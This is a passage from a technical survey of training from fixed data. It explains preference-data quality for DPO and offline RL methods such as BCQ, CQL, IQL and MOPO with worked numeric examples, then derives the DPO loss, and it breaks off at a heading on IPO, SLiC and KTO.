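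Bounding the largest ratio is also stricter than necessary for a model that generalizes. A dataset lacks almost any particular long response, but it may contain a similar one. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) compares errors instead of probabilities. The error for a response is the difference between the learned and target log-probabilities, minus the average of that difference over the data's responses to the same prompt. The paper's condition is that the mean squared error on the target policy's responses is at most a constant C times the mean squared error on the data's responses. A bounded probability ratio guarantees this, but the condition can also hold without one if the model's errors on responses in the data are a good guide to its errors on other responses.

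#### Counting rare outputs

An output that the behaviour policy can produce may still be missing from the dataset. If its probability is 0.2%, it will appear twice on average in 1,000 independent samples, but there is about a 13.5% chance (0.998¹⁰⁰⁰) that it won't appear at all. It would take about 1,500 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the target policy would produce this output half the time, the coverage ratio is 250. An output that doesn't appear in 1,000 samples could still have a probability as high as about 0.3% under the behaviour policy.

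Preference datasets often hold only two or four responses per prompt, so counting kinds of response across prompts makes more sense than counting them within each one. Useful kinds include refusals, admissions of uncertainty, answers in other languages and recoveries from a failed tool call. The trainer can draw a few hundred responses from the starting model, sort them the same way and look for kinds that are common there but rare in the dataset. The preferred and rejected responses need separate counts because training doesn't directly correct a typical failure that never appears among the rejected responses.

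A DPO update can change the probability of responses that the data distribution never produces, because a language model's responses share parameters. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, state a theorem that these probabilities stay unchanged, but it cannot hold literally for a language model. The change can be large. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to prefer responses with three bold section headings to responses with two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings to 81.1, because it made nearly every word a heading. No pair in the dataset showed that more headings could be worse.

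### Why diversity, quality and closeness conflict

A dataset is diverse if it contains many kinds of output, high-quality if the outputs are good, and close to the starting model if that model could plausibly have produced them. Improving one of these properties often worsens another. Keeping only the best response to each prompt raises quality but reduces diversity, because it removes the examples of failure. Taking responses from a stronger model also raises quality but moves the data away from the starting model. The starting model's own samples are close to it, but most are no better than its usual output.

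*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) places datasets for control on a spectrum. It runs from expert data, which have a concentrability coefficient of 1 for the best policy and suit imitation, to data that cover all states and actions, which suit standard offline RL. In the paper's analysis, with N samples, the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/N near the expert end and 1/√N elsewhere. A hundred times as much data would cut the shortfall to a hundredth near the expert end and to a tenth elsewhere. Most real datasets lie between the two ends, and the trainer often does not know where.

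### Better preferred responses or a wider gap

Pan and colleagues tested which matters more in preference data, the quality of the preferred response or its distance from the rejected one. They used a reward model to sort five responses per prompt into quality tiers. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had already had supervised fine-tuning, on response pairs for about 41,600 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. Before this training, the model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score was 12.7. When they kept the rejected response in the worst tier and raised the preferred one from the low tier to the best, the score after training rose from 25.8 to 36.5. When they kept the preferred response in the best tier and lowered the rejected one from the high tier to the worst, it rose only from 33.6 to 36.5.

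In a second experiment, Pan and colleagues built datasets that differed mainly in the quality of the preferred responses or in the gap between preferred and rejected responses. On AlpacaEval, better preferred responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points, and a wider gap added 3.0 to 4.6. The second range overstates the effect of the gap, because the preferred responses in the wide-gap datasets also had better reward scores. With identical preferred responses, a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. The effect of quality may be specific to the benchmark, since Pan and colleagues used a reward model to define quality and AlpacaEval uses another model to score responses. The change that added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval added only 0.7 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

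*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) also finds that better preferred responses help, but that the gap between preferred and rejected responses can be too small. It measures a response's quality by how far its reward is from the mean for that prompt. Rejected responses two standard deviations below the mean worked better than the worst available. Pairing a preferred response two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected one that was one standard deviation above it gave a win rate of 34.63%, well below that of wider pairs.

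*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reports better results from selecting pairs by how difficult they are for the model, measured by implicit rewards, than from an existing method that selects by margin. The two findings are compatible if the best pairs differ clearly in quality but the model does not yet tell them apart.

### Pairs written by weaker models

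Geng and colleagues used the same starting model as Pan and colleagues but focused on the gap in quality between the responses in each pair. They took the preferred responses from Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, and the rejected ones from the 1.5B version, with no judge to check which was better. DPO on these pairs raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on Tülu 3's own preference dataset, which was built with much larger models and GPT-4o as judge, raised it to 63.0.

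The 3B model's average of 57.5 was about the same as the starting model's, and it scored much higher on the MATH benchmark (63.1 versus 31.2). Pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B models give cleaner evidence on GSM8K, because the 1.5B model scored 66.2 there and the starting model scored 76.0. Training on those pairs raised the starting model's score to 79.8, so it improved by preferring answers from a model worse than itself. In another test, supervised fine-tuning on weaker models' preferred responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

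Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 larger-over-smaller pairings of seven Qwen models. Performance rose with the average quality gap up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the preferred responses beyond the quality of the starting model's own added little. Training on pairs that paired a 72B response, as the preferred one, with a 32B or 14B response made the starting model worse. The probabilities of both responses fell during that training, and they suspect that this does most harm when even the rejected responses are much better than the model's own. The labels did not have to be perfect. GPT-4o judged the larger model's response better in 80.5% of pairs, and relabelling with GPT-4o gave an average of 62.9.

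They also prove a version of the result for logistic regression, where a student learns to prefer one teacher's labels to another's. Let α be the cosine similarity between a model's parameters and the true ones, so that higher is better. Training for a suitable time improves the student with high probability if

(α of better teacher − α of worse teacher) × (1 − α of student²) > α of student × overlap,

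where the overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own errors. With teachers at 0.5 and 0.3 and a student at 0.8, the overlap must stay below 0.09. For a student at 0.95, the limit is about 0.02. A strong student can therefore learn from weak teachers, but it has less tolerance for shared mistakes. In high dimensions, randomly placed errors overlap very little. Language models trained on similar text may well share more of their errors than that.

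#### Where the studies disagree

The two main studies disagree about how much it helps to improve preferred responses beyond the starting model's own. Pan and colleagues found large further gains on AlpacaEval, while Geng and colleagues found very small ones in an average of 11 tests. The difference in benchmarks explains part of the disagreement. The studies also varied quality differently: Pan and colleagues selected individual responses, while Geng and colleagues changed the model that wrote them. In Pan and colleagues' data, supervised fine-tuning on the best responses alone scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval, close to DPO's 36.5, so imitation could account for most of the gain. When the preferred responses are worse than the model's own, imitating them does harm, and any gain has to come from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses.

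*Olmo 3* (2025), a later report on an open model, found that further supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made the model worse, but that pairing the same text with even worse responses gave a useful training signal. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested preference data in which all the responses came from just two models, one large and one small. The model it trained, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, started with an average of 40.2 over seven benchmarks. Preferring Qwen3 32B's responses to Qwen3 0.6B's added 0.2 points, and preferring OLMo 2 32B's to OLMo 2 1B's added 1.3, while a mixed preference dataset added 3.2. A large difference in model size did not guarantee a large gain in this test, though a 1.5B model may respond differently from the 8B models in the earlier work.

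The choice of loss can also matter more than the data. Agarwal and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model on the same set of preferences between summaries with two different losses. Quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed with DPO's logistic loss, while it rose at a similar rate and stayed stable with a squared loss. Published scores for different datasets are therefore hard to compare, since the training usually differs too. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes its study of five open preference datasets as the first systematic comparison with training held fixed.

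### Matching the data to a method

| What the dataset contains | Suitable family of methods |
|---|---|
| Good demonstrations without labels | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Logged actions with rewards over many steps | Offline RL that limits trust in untested actions, or imitation if an expert produced nearly all the data |
| Scored outputs with behaviour probabilities | Reweighting, if the behaviour policy is close to the current one |
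| Several scored responses per prompt | Losses that use the size of the score differences, or fine-tuning on the best responses |
| Success flags | Fine-tuning on the successes, or pairs of a success and a failure on the same prompt |
| Preference pairs likely under the starting model | DPO and similar losses |
| Preference pairs unlikely under the starting model | Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses first, if they are better than the model's own |
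| No examples of an important kind of output | New data before any training |

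## Offline RL: using logged rewards without trusting untested actions

A log of states, actions and rewards is more informative than a set of demonstrations, because the rewards show which of the recorded actions turned out well. But the log has no rewards for actions that were never taken. Suppose a robot often reached a certain state and took actions 1 and 2 equally often there. The total reward that followed averaged 1.0 after action 1 and 0.5 after action 2. The network that estimates Q gives action 3 a value of 3.0, but the robot never tried that action in this state, so its true value could be anything.

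Plain Q-learning picks action 3 and uses its estimated value in the targets for earlier states. For a transition that leads into this state with a reward of 0, the target is 0.99 × 3.0 = 2.97, although the best recorded action would give a target of only 0.99. This is called extrapolation error. Offline RL methods address it by restricting the actions the policy may take, lowering the estimates of untested actions, or not computing those estimates.

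### Keeping the policy close to recorded actions

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) in the same paper that defined extrapolation error. In its simplest version, for a small number of states and actions, it changes only the maximum in the Q-learning target:

target = reward + γ × highest Q(s′, a′) among the actions a′ recorded in s′.

In the example, this rule picks action 1 and passes back 0.99. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in a problem without randomness, the rule converges to the best policy that uses only recorded transitions, provided the log also contains what happened after each recorded step. From any state in the dataset, that policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy. The proof does not extend to problems with random outcomes. If action 2 had a single lucky record worth 2.0, the rule would pick it over action 1, which reliably gives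 1.0.

A robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the policy can't look up which actions were recorded in its current state. The full BCQ algorithm therefore trains a generative model to imitate the actions in the dataset and draws n candidates from it. A second network can shift each candidate by at most Φ, and the policy takes the candidate with the highest Q. With n = 1 and Φ = 0 this is close to imitation, and as both grow it approaches Q-learning. In the example, a single candidate would be action 2 half the time, while ten candidates would include action 1 99.9% of the time. But if action 1 made up only 1% of the records, ten candidates would include it less than 10% of the time.

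BCQ also trains two Q-networks and gives the lower estimate more weight in the target. If the two estimates for action 3 were 3.0 and 0.2, a weight of 0.75 on the lower one would give 0.9, which is less than action 1's value. The weighting only helps where the two networks disagree.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, argue that BCQ keeps the policy too close to the behaviour policy's habits. Their method, BEAR, limits which actions the policy may take but not how often it takes them:

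policy probability of a = 0 wherever the behaviour probability of a is below ε.

This rules out action 3 and still lets the policy take action 1 every time. A limit on KL divergence would be stricter. If the policy had to stay within a KL divergence of 0.1 from the recorded half-and-half split, it could take action 1 only about 72% of the time, which would give an average value of 0.86.

The behaviour probabilities are usually unknown, so BEAR applies its rule only approximately. It measures the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between a few actions drawn from the policy and a few from the data, and keeps it below 0.05. With so few samples, the distance depends mostly on whether the policy's actions fall within the range of the recorded ones. Kumar and colleagues found that four samples worked somewhat better than ten.

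They also prove a bound that shows what is at stake in choosing the set of allowed policies. For γ = 0.99 it comes to

shortfall from the best policy ≤ 9,900 × C × δ + 100 × α.

Here δ is the error of a single backup, averaged over the data. C is a concentrability coefficient, which grows as the allowed policies move away from the data, and α is the loss from ruling out better actions. Allowing more policies raises C and lowers α. The constants are too large for the bound to predict performance.

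#### A penalty for distance

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take an existing online algorithm, TD3, and add a single term. TD3 trains one network to choose actions and two others to estimate Q, and uses the lower of the two estimates in its targets. The new version, TD3+BC, chooses the policy π that maximizes the average over the dataset of

λ × Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

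where a is the recorded action. The second term is ordinary imitation, also called behaviour cloning (the BC in the name).

The choice now depends on how far apart the actions are. Suppose actions 1, 2 and 3 are at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line. Their average squared distances from the recorded actions are 0.5, 0.5 and 6.5, so their scores are λ − 0.5, 0.5λ − 0.5 and 3λ − 6.5. Action 1 scores highest if λ is below 3, and action 3 scores highest if λ is above 3. If the policy can also choose positions in between, a very small λ moves it towards 0.5. That position is halfway between the recorded actions, and nobody has tried it either.

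The right λ would also depend on the scale of the rewards, so implementations divide Q by its average absolute value in the batch, as *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes. TD3+BC's only other change to TD3 is to rescale every state feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Fujimoto and Gu report that TD3+BC matched more elaborate methods on D4RL, the standard collection of offline RL datasets, and ran in less than half the time. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduces ReBRAC, which adds several later design choices to TD3+BC.

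### Copying the better actions more often

Ordinary imitation would copy actions 1 and 2 equally often, for an average value of 0.75. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) keeps the imitation loss but gives each recorded action the weight

exp( advantage / temperature ).

The baseline for this advantage is the average return of the policy that collected the data (*Q-Value Weighted Regression*, 2021). The advantage is therefore +0.25 for action 1 and −0.25 for action 2. The new policy takes action 1 about 62% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 99.3% of the time at 0.1. Action 3 has no records, so it has no weight at any temperature, although a neural network may still give some probability to unrecorded actions that resemble the recorded ones.

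Low temperatures can make training depend on very few records. With a temperature of 0.1, an advantage of 1 gives a weight of about 22,000, so implementations usually cap the weights. The original algorithm collected new data between rounds of fitting, a step that offline use omits.

### Lowering the estimates of untested actions

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) leaves all actions available and changes their estimated values. Its method, CQL, adds a penalty to the usual Q-learning loss so that the estimates become lower bounds on the true values. *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025), which applies CQL to teams of agents, gives the penalty in its basic form:

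α × ( average Q over sampled actions − average Q over recorded actions ).

If the actions are sampled uniformly, for instance, each of the three is equally likely, and the penalty lowers the estimated value of action 3 and raises the other two. The rewards in the data then pull the estimates for the recorded actions back towards 1.0 and 0.5, but the data has no reward for action 3 that would pull its estimate back up.

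A common variant replaces the first average with log Σ exp Q, which pushes down most on the highest estimate. The push on each action's estimate is proportional to the action's softmax probability, which in the example is 0.82 for action 3 and 0.11 for action 1. Suppose training on the logged rewards keeps the estimates for the two recorded actions at 1.0 and 0.5. With α = 1, four steps of size 1 lower the estimate for action 3 from 3.0 to about 2.18, 1.51, 1.00 and then 0.62. Action 1 now has the highest estimate, so the policy picks it.

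The penalty would lower action 3's estimated value in the same way if its true value were 3.0. If α is small, action 3 may still have the highest estimate, especially if the network links its value to those of good recorded actions nearby.

### Learning only from recorded actions

CQL computes a value for action 3 and then corrects it. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), never asks for that value during training. It trains a second network, V(s), to estimate how well the policy could do from a state with the better recorded actions. An average of the recorded actions' values would be too low, because it includes the poor ones, so IQL uses an expectile, a kind of average that counts errors on one side more heavily. The loss is

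|τ − 1(u < 0)| × u², with u = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, the loss gives a weight of 0.9 to actions better than V and 0.1 to actions worse than V. For the two recorded values, the solution satisfies

0.9 × (1.0 − V) = 0.1 × (V − 0.5),

so V = 0.95. At τ = 0.5 it would be the mean, 0.75, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches 1.0, the best recorded value.

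*Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) gives the other two losses. One fits Q(s, a) to reward + γ × V(s′), so the preceding state in the example gets a target of 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94. The other trains the policy by advantage-weighted regression, using Q − V as the advantage. At a temperature of 0.1, the policy again chooses action 1 with probability 99.3%, because changing V multiplies both weights by the same factor. The expectile therefore affects the values of earlier states but not the action probabilities in this state.

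The expectile also depends on how often the behaviour policy took the good action. If action 1 made up 1% of the records, V would be only about 0.54 at τ = 0.9 and 0.75 at τ = 0.99. A higher τ moves V closer to the value of a rare good action but also makes V more sensitive to overestimates among the recorded actions. IQL averages over random outcomes when it fits Q and applies the expectile only when it fits V, so a lucky outcome does not raise an action's estimated value much if the action has enough other records.

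### Generating substitute experience

Offline RL can also use the log to train a model of the environment, which predicts the next state and reward for any action. The policy then trains on new experience simulated by this model, but a policy that maximizes predicted reward tends to find actions whose rewards the model overestimates. Both of the main methods therefore train several models on the same data and treat differences between their predictions as a sign of uncertainty.

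*MOPO* (2020) generates short stretches of synthetic experience from states in the dataset and trains on these together with the real data. It subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward:

penalized reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty.

*Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) explains that the uncertainty is the largest standard deviation in the ensemble. Suppose the models predict a value of 1.0 for action 1, with an uncertainty of 0.1, and a value of 3.0 for action 3, with an uncertainty of 2.5. With λ = 1, the penalized values are 0.9 and 0.5, so MOPO picks action 1. With λ = 0.5, they are 0.95 and 1.75, so it picks action 3. The choice changes at a λ of about 0.83.

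*MOReL* (2020) uses a cutoff instead. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the method measures the largest distance between any two of its models' predictions of the next state. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the simulated episode moves to a state called HALT, which has a large negative reward. Action 3 would lead there, so the policy would pick action 1. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related method that ends the episode with a reward of 0. This discourages unknown actions only if the policy could otherwise expect positive rewards. If every step had a negative reward, the policy would gain by ending the episode early.

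These methods can recommend an untested action when the data support it indirectly, whereas a strict limit to recorded actions would rule it out. If the models' estimates for action 3 were all close to 3.0, with an uncertainty of only 0.2, MOPO with λ = 1 would value the action at 2.8 and take it. However, models trained on the same data can all have the same error, and then both their disagreement and the penalty are small.

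### What pessimism guarantees

Although their mechanisms differ, CQL, MOPO and MOReL all treat an action with little evidence as worse than its estimate. A short argument shows what this achieves. Suppose every estimate has a margin at least as large as its error, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate minus margin. Call its choice a, and let b be any other action. Then

true value of a ≥ estimate of a − margin of a
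≥ estimate of b − margin of b
≥ true value of b − 2 × margin of b.

The policy therefore falls short of b by at most twice b's margin, however wrong the other estimates are. With margins of 0.1 for the recorded actions and 5.0 for action 3, the scores are 0.9, 0.4 and −2.0, and the policy picks action 1. If the best action is one of the recorded ones, the shortfall is at most 0.2. A policy that picked the highest raw estimate could fall short by b's margin plus the margin of the action it picked, which here is 0.1 + 5.0 = 5.1. To keep that sum small, the trainer would need good data on every action whose estimate might be too high.

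*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) extends this to tasks with many steps. With high probability, the learned policy falls short of the best policy by at most twice the expected sum of the margins along the best policy's path. The dataset therefore needs to cover only one good policy for the learned policy to perform well. *MOReL* proves a related bound for its own algorithm and shows that no offline algorithm can improve on it in the worst case.

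The guarantee does not prevent the policy from missing a good action that nobody recorded. If action 3 really is worth 3.0, the bound allows a shortfall of 10, and the pessimistic policy will miss it. The guarantee also holds only if the margins exceed the errors. Theory can supply such margins for simple classes of problem, but for neural networks, ensemble disagreement is only a substitute for them.

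### When offline RL beats imitation

Offline RL does better than imitation when good behaviour is spread over several recorded runs. Suppose one run goes from the start to a junction and then to a dead end, while another reaches the same junction from elsewhere and continues to a goal with a reward of 1. Neither run goes from the start to the goal. A policy that imitates both runs turns toward the goal at the junction only half the time. A policy that imitates only the successful run has no example of what to do at the start.

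Backups can join the two runs. The best recorded action at the junction is worth 1, so BCQ's rule gives the move from the start to the junction a value of 0.99. The resulting policy follows the first half of one run and the second half of the other, which is called stitching. Advantage-weighted regression in its original form can fail to stitch the runs because it scores the move by the return that followed it in the log, which was 0. It would give more weight to any other recorded move from the start that earned 0.3. IQL with τ = 0.9 would value the junction at 0.9 and correctly choose the move toward it. This all assumes that the two runs pass through the same state, or through states similar enough for the network to generalize between them.

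Kumar and colleagues compared BEAR, BCQ and plain TD3 on simulated robots, using data from three kinds of behaviour policy. They used five random seeds and included imitation as a baseline.

| Data collected by | Plain TD3 | BCQ | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random policy | Often did well | Poor, close to imitation | Better than the average return in the data |
| A partly trained policy | Far worse than BEAR | Often level with imitation | Best, by large margins |
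| A near-optimal policy | Failed | Did well | Matched the policy that collected the data |

Offline RL gained most from data that mixed good and bad actions. Random data include every kind of action, so few of the actions that plain TD3 evaluated were untested. Near-optimal data leave little to improve, so imitation is hard to beat. In Fujimoto and colleagues' tests, imitation did best on expert data. They also tested data from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. Imitation did poorly on these data, while BCQ clearly outperformed the noisy expert.

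#### Results on D4RL

*D4RL* (2020) introduced the datasets that most later papers use for such comparisons. *Minari* (2026), a library that now hosts them, lists 31 datasets for locomotion, manipulation and navigation, with data from planners, RL agents, people and imitation policies. Some datasets deliberately mix sources. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes the "medium-expert" datasets as equal parts expert and suboptimal data. The navigation tasks include mazes in which the policy can benefit from joining parts of different runs.

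Published D4RL scores are hard to compare because many authors chose their settings by testing policies in the simulator. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) retested ten algorithms on nine D4RL datasets and counted the simulator tests used to choose settings. For each algorithm, they trained 20 policies with settings drawn at random from the ranges in the original papers. They repeatedly took eight of these policies, used a fixed number of test episodes to choose one, and recorded its true average score.

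No algorithm did well on every dataset. ReBRAC ranked first on five of the nine datasets for at least one number of test episodes, and IQL did so on four. Outside the locomotion datasets, the model-based methods MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked above sixth or beat imitation. Their inventors had developed them only on locomotion tasks. They also had help that a real application would lack, because the retest followed the standard implementations, which use the simulator's own rule for when an episode ends. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert level even when the dataset contains expert behaviour.

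Jackson and colleagues got better results than either of the two strongest methods, ReBRAC and IQL, by replacing ReBRAC's imitation term with IQL's advantage-weighted version. Across all numbers of test episodes, the combined method consistently beat ReBRAC on six of nine datasets and consistently lost to it on one. It consistently beat IQL on seven. They had used the same nine datasets to find the strong components, so an independent test on other tasks would be more convincing.

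### The difficulty of choosing how cautious to be

In the example, TD3+BC changes its choice at λ = 3 and MOPO at λ = 0.83. The log contains no evidence about which side of the threshold is right, because that depends on the true value of action 3. Too little caution leads the policy to act on an error, while too much keeps it close to the behaviour policy, which seriously hurts performance if the data are poor, as BCQ's results on random data show. The training loss does not show which side is right either, since a policy can fit the recorded rewards perfectly and still be wrong about everything else.

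The direct way to evaluate a policy is to run it, which offline RL is meant to avoid. Off-policy evaluation estimates the policy's value from stored data instead, but these estimates also become less reliable as the policy moves away from the data. Fujimoto and Gu found that CQL's performance dropped sharply on many D4RL tasks when they removed implementation changes that were not part of its central idea, such as an initial phase of pure imitation. Someone with a new dataset and no simulator would have no simple way to find out which of these changes to keep.

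Results from only a few test episodes can be misleading. On one dataset for the simulated robot Hopper, Jackson and colleagues found a group of ReBRAC policies with a lower average score than the others but a higher best score. One lucky episode could make a policy from this group look like the best, and at first more testing made the selection worse. Fujimoto and Gu found that an individual offline-trained policy's worst score in ten test episodes was often far below its average, whereas policies trained online with TD3 usually varied little. Scores also changed considerably between the last few checkpoints, so the result could depend on an arbitrary stopping point.

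Computing time is a minor obstacle by comparison. In Jackson and colleagues' implementation, a million updates on a simulated running task took 3.1 minutes for TD3+BC, 4.0 for IQL, 9.8 for CQL and 14.0 for MOPO on one GPU. A trainer can easily produce dozens of policies with different levels of caution, but needs test episodes to choose among them. If test episodes are available, it is safer to fix the range of settings beforehand and test each candidate several times.

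### Larger datasets and longer backups

Most of this evidence comes from small datasets. *Minari* reports 338 datasets with 55 million steps in total, or about 163,000 each on average. The collection is only slightly larger than the Atari dataset of 50 million transitions on which standard algorithms did well. Rankings on D4RL are therefore weak evidence of how algorithms would perform with a hundred times as much data. More data would help if it covered new actions, but a larger sample of the same narrow behaviour would leave action 3 untested.

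The length of the task matters as well. In the earlier example of ten untested actions, an error of 1.54 per backup grew towards 154. If each backup instead added up the recorded rewards over ten steps before using an estimate, the limit would be the solution of

bias = 1.54 + 0.99¹⁰ × bias,

which is about 16. The drawback is that the rewards in between came from the behaviour policy's actions, so the estimate moves towards that policy's value.

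Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make use of this drawback. They combine conservative value estimates with backups over several recorded steps, and the pull towards the behaviour policy's value acts as a constraint. They report that their method reduces the excessive pessimism of earlier conservative methods and consistently outperforms methods with one-step backups on D4RL. Their theory also guarantees that the learned policy performs at least as well as the behaviour policy.

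### From offline to online training

If the policy will keep learning after deployment, caution in offline training can slow that learning. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline training should in this case preserve the policy's ability to improve. If an offline method leaves action 3 with a probability of 0.1%, the policy will need 1,000 visits to this state, on average, to try the action once. At 5%, it would need 20 visits.

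They favour a Bayesian approach, in which the policy takes account of several environments that all fit the data. Suppose action 3 is worth 3.0 in half of them and −2.0 in the other half. Its average value is 0.5, so for a single decision action 1 is better, at 1.0. If the same decision will come up ten times, the policy can try action 3 once and then keep whichever action is better. This gives an average of 0.5 the first time and 2.0 each of the other nine times, or 18.5 in total, compared with 10 for always taking action 1. If the bad case were −20 instead, the total would be 9.5 and the trial would not be worthwhile. The right amount of caution depends on how often the policy can use what it learns and how bad a failed trial would be.

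This is a position paper, and some evidence goes against its argument. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports state-of-the-art results on D4RL when ReBRAC continues training online, although ReBRAC keeps the policy close to the data and was not designed for this use. Ni and colleagues accept that some conservatism may still be necessary. They are concerned about methods that rule out actions so firmly that later experience cannot restore them.

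Pessimistic values can also cause trouble when training moves online. Suppose offline training has lowered the estimate for action 1 from 1.0 to 0.2. If the policy then tries action 3 online and receives 0.4, action 3 looks like an improvement, and the policy may abandon the better action. Cal-QL addresses this by keeping estimates from falling below the returns in the data, so the estimate for action 1 would stay at 1.0.

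Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Sigmoid-Bounded Entropy for Real-World Robot Learning*, report that methods that train offline first still need large datasets and can be unstable. They attribute part of the instability to the entropy bonus, a term in many online algorithms that rewards varied actions. For continuous actions, this bonus can be negative. For example, it is about −1.4 at the centre of the policy's action distribution when the standard deviation is 0.1. A negative bonus lowers the estimated value of the policy's usual actions, which makes untested ones look better by comparison. Wu and colleagues use a bonus that is always positive instead, keep a CQL-style penalty, and apply an imitation term only when the policy strays far from the expert's action.

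Their method trains online from the beginning, with a single expert run as its only prior data. On D4RL manipulation tasks, it reached a 100% success rate sooner than Cal-QL, IQL and other baselines that started from the same run. It also learned four tasks on real robots from camera images. The comparison favours their method because it was built for one demonstration, while the baselines were meant for large logs. The results are therefore more useful for deciding what to do when offline data are scarce than for deciding how best to use a large dataset.

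## Training on preference pairs without a reward model

Offline RL relies on logged rewards, which a preference dataset lacks. RLHF gets rewards from a reward model that scores fresh samples. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on the stored pairs, without a reward model or sampling.

### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

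RLHF looks for the policy with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL(policy || reference).

For any one prompt, the solution is

optimal probability = reference probability × exp( reward / β ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of reference probability × exp(reward / β) over all responses. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If q stands for this distribution, the objective equals β × log Z − β × KL(policy || q). Z does not depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, and that happens only when the policy equals q.

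Responses A, B and C from earlier have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and rewards of 1, 0 and −1. With β = 1, their values before division by Z are 1.359, 0.400 and 0.037, so Z is 1.796 and the optimal policy assigns them probabilities of 0.757, 0.223 and 0.020. Its average reward is 0.74, up from 0.40 for the reference.

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues get around this by solving the equation for the reward:

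reward = β × log( optimal probability / reference probability ) + β × log Z.

The first term is the implicit reward. It is 0.41 for A and −0.59 for B, and adding log Z = 0.59 gives back the true rewards of 1 and 0.

The Bradley–Terry model relates the preference labels to rewards by setting the probability of preferring one response to another to σ(difference in reward). Zeng and colleagues explain that this formula follows if people perceive each reward with an independent random error drawn from a Gumbel distribution and choose whichever response seems better. Both rewards contain the same β × log Z, so it cancels in the difference. For A and B, the implicit rewards differ by 0.41 + 0.59 = 1, which gives a preference probability of 73%, the same as with the true rewards.

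The last step puts the policy in training in place of the optimal one and makes the recorded labels as probable as possible:

DPO loss = −log σ( implicit reward of preferred response − implicit reward of rejected response ).

The difference inside the brackets is the implicit-reward margin. Computing it takes four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference. Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course that the trainer can compute the reference values in advance, which cuts peak memory by about half.

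Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has an equivalent of this form. The two differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, so they lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

### What stands in for the missing parts

| In RLHF | In DPO |
|---|---|
| A score from the reward model | The implicit reward |
| A bad sample from the current policy | The rejected response in the dataset |
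| A KL penalty measured on the policy's own samples | The reference probabilities of the two stored responses |

All three substitutes are weaker than the originals. The implicit reward comes from the policy's own probabilities, so it offers no independent check on them. The rejected response shows a mistake by the behaviour policy that the current policy may never make. The reference probabilities constrain the policy only on responses in the dataset, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF applies to whatever the policy generates.

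Each DPO update moves the parameters in the direction

β × σ(−margin) × ( gradient of log preferred probability − gradient of log rejected probability ).

The factor σ(−margin) weights each pair. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so the margin is 0 and the weight is 0.5. The weight falls to about 0.12 at a margin of 2 and rises to 0.88 at a margin of −2, when the policy has moved the wrong way. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weight, the language model can degenerate.

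The margin includes β, so its size is easy to misread. With β = 0.1, a margin of 2 means that the ratio of preferred to rejected probability has grown by a factor of e²⁰, about 500 million. Spread over 200 tokens, that is a factor of only about 1.1 per token.

### IPO, SLiC and KTO

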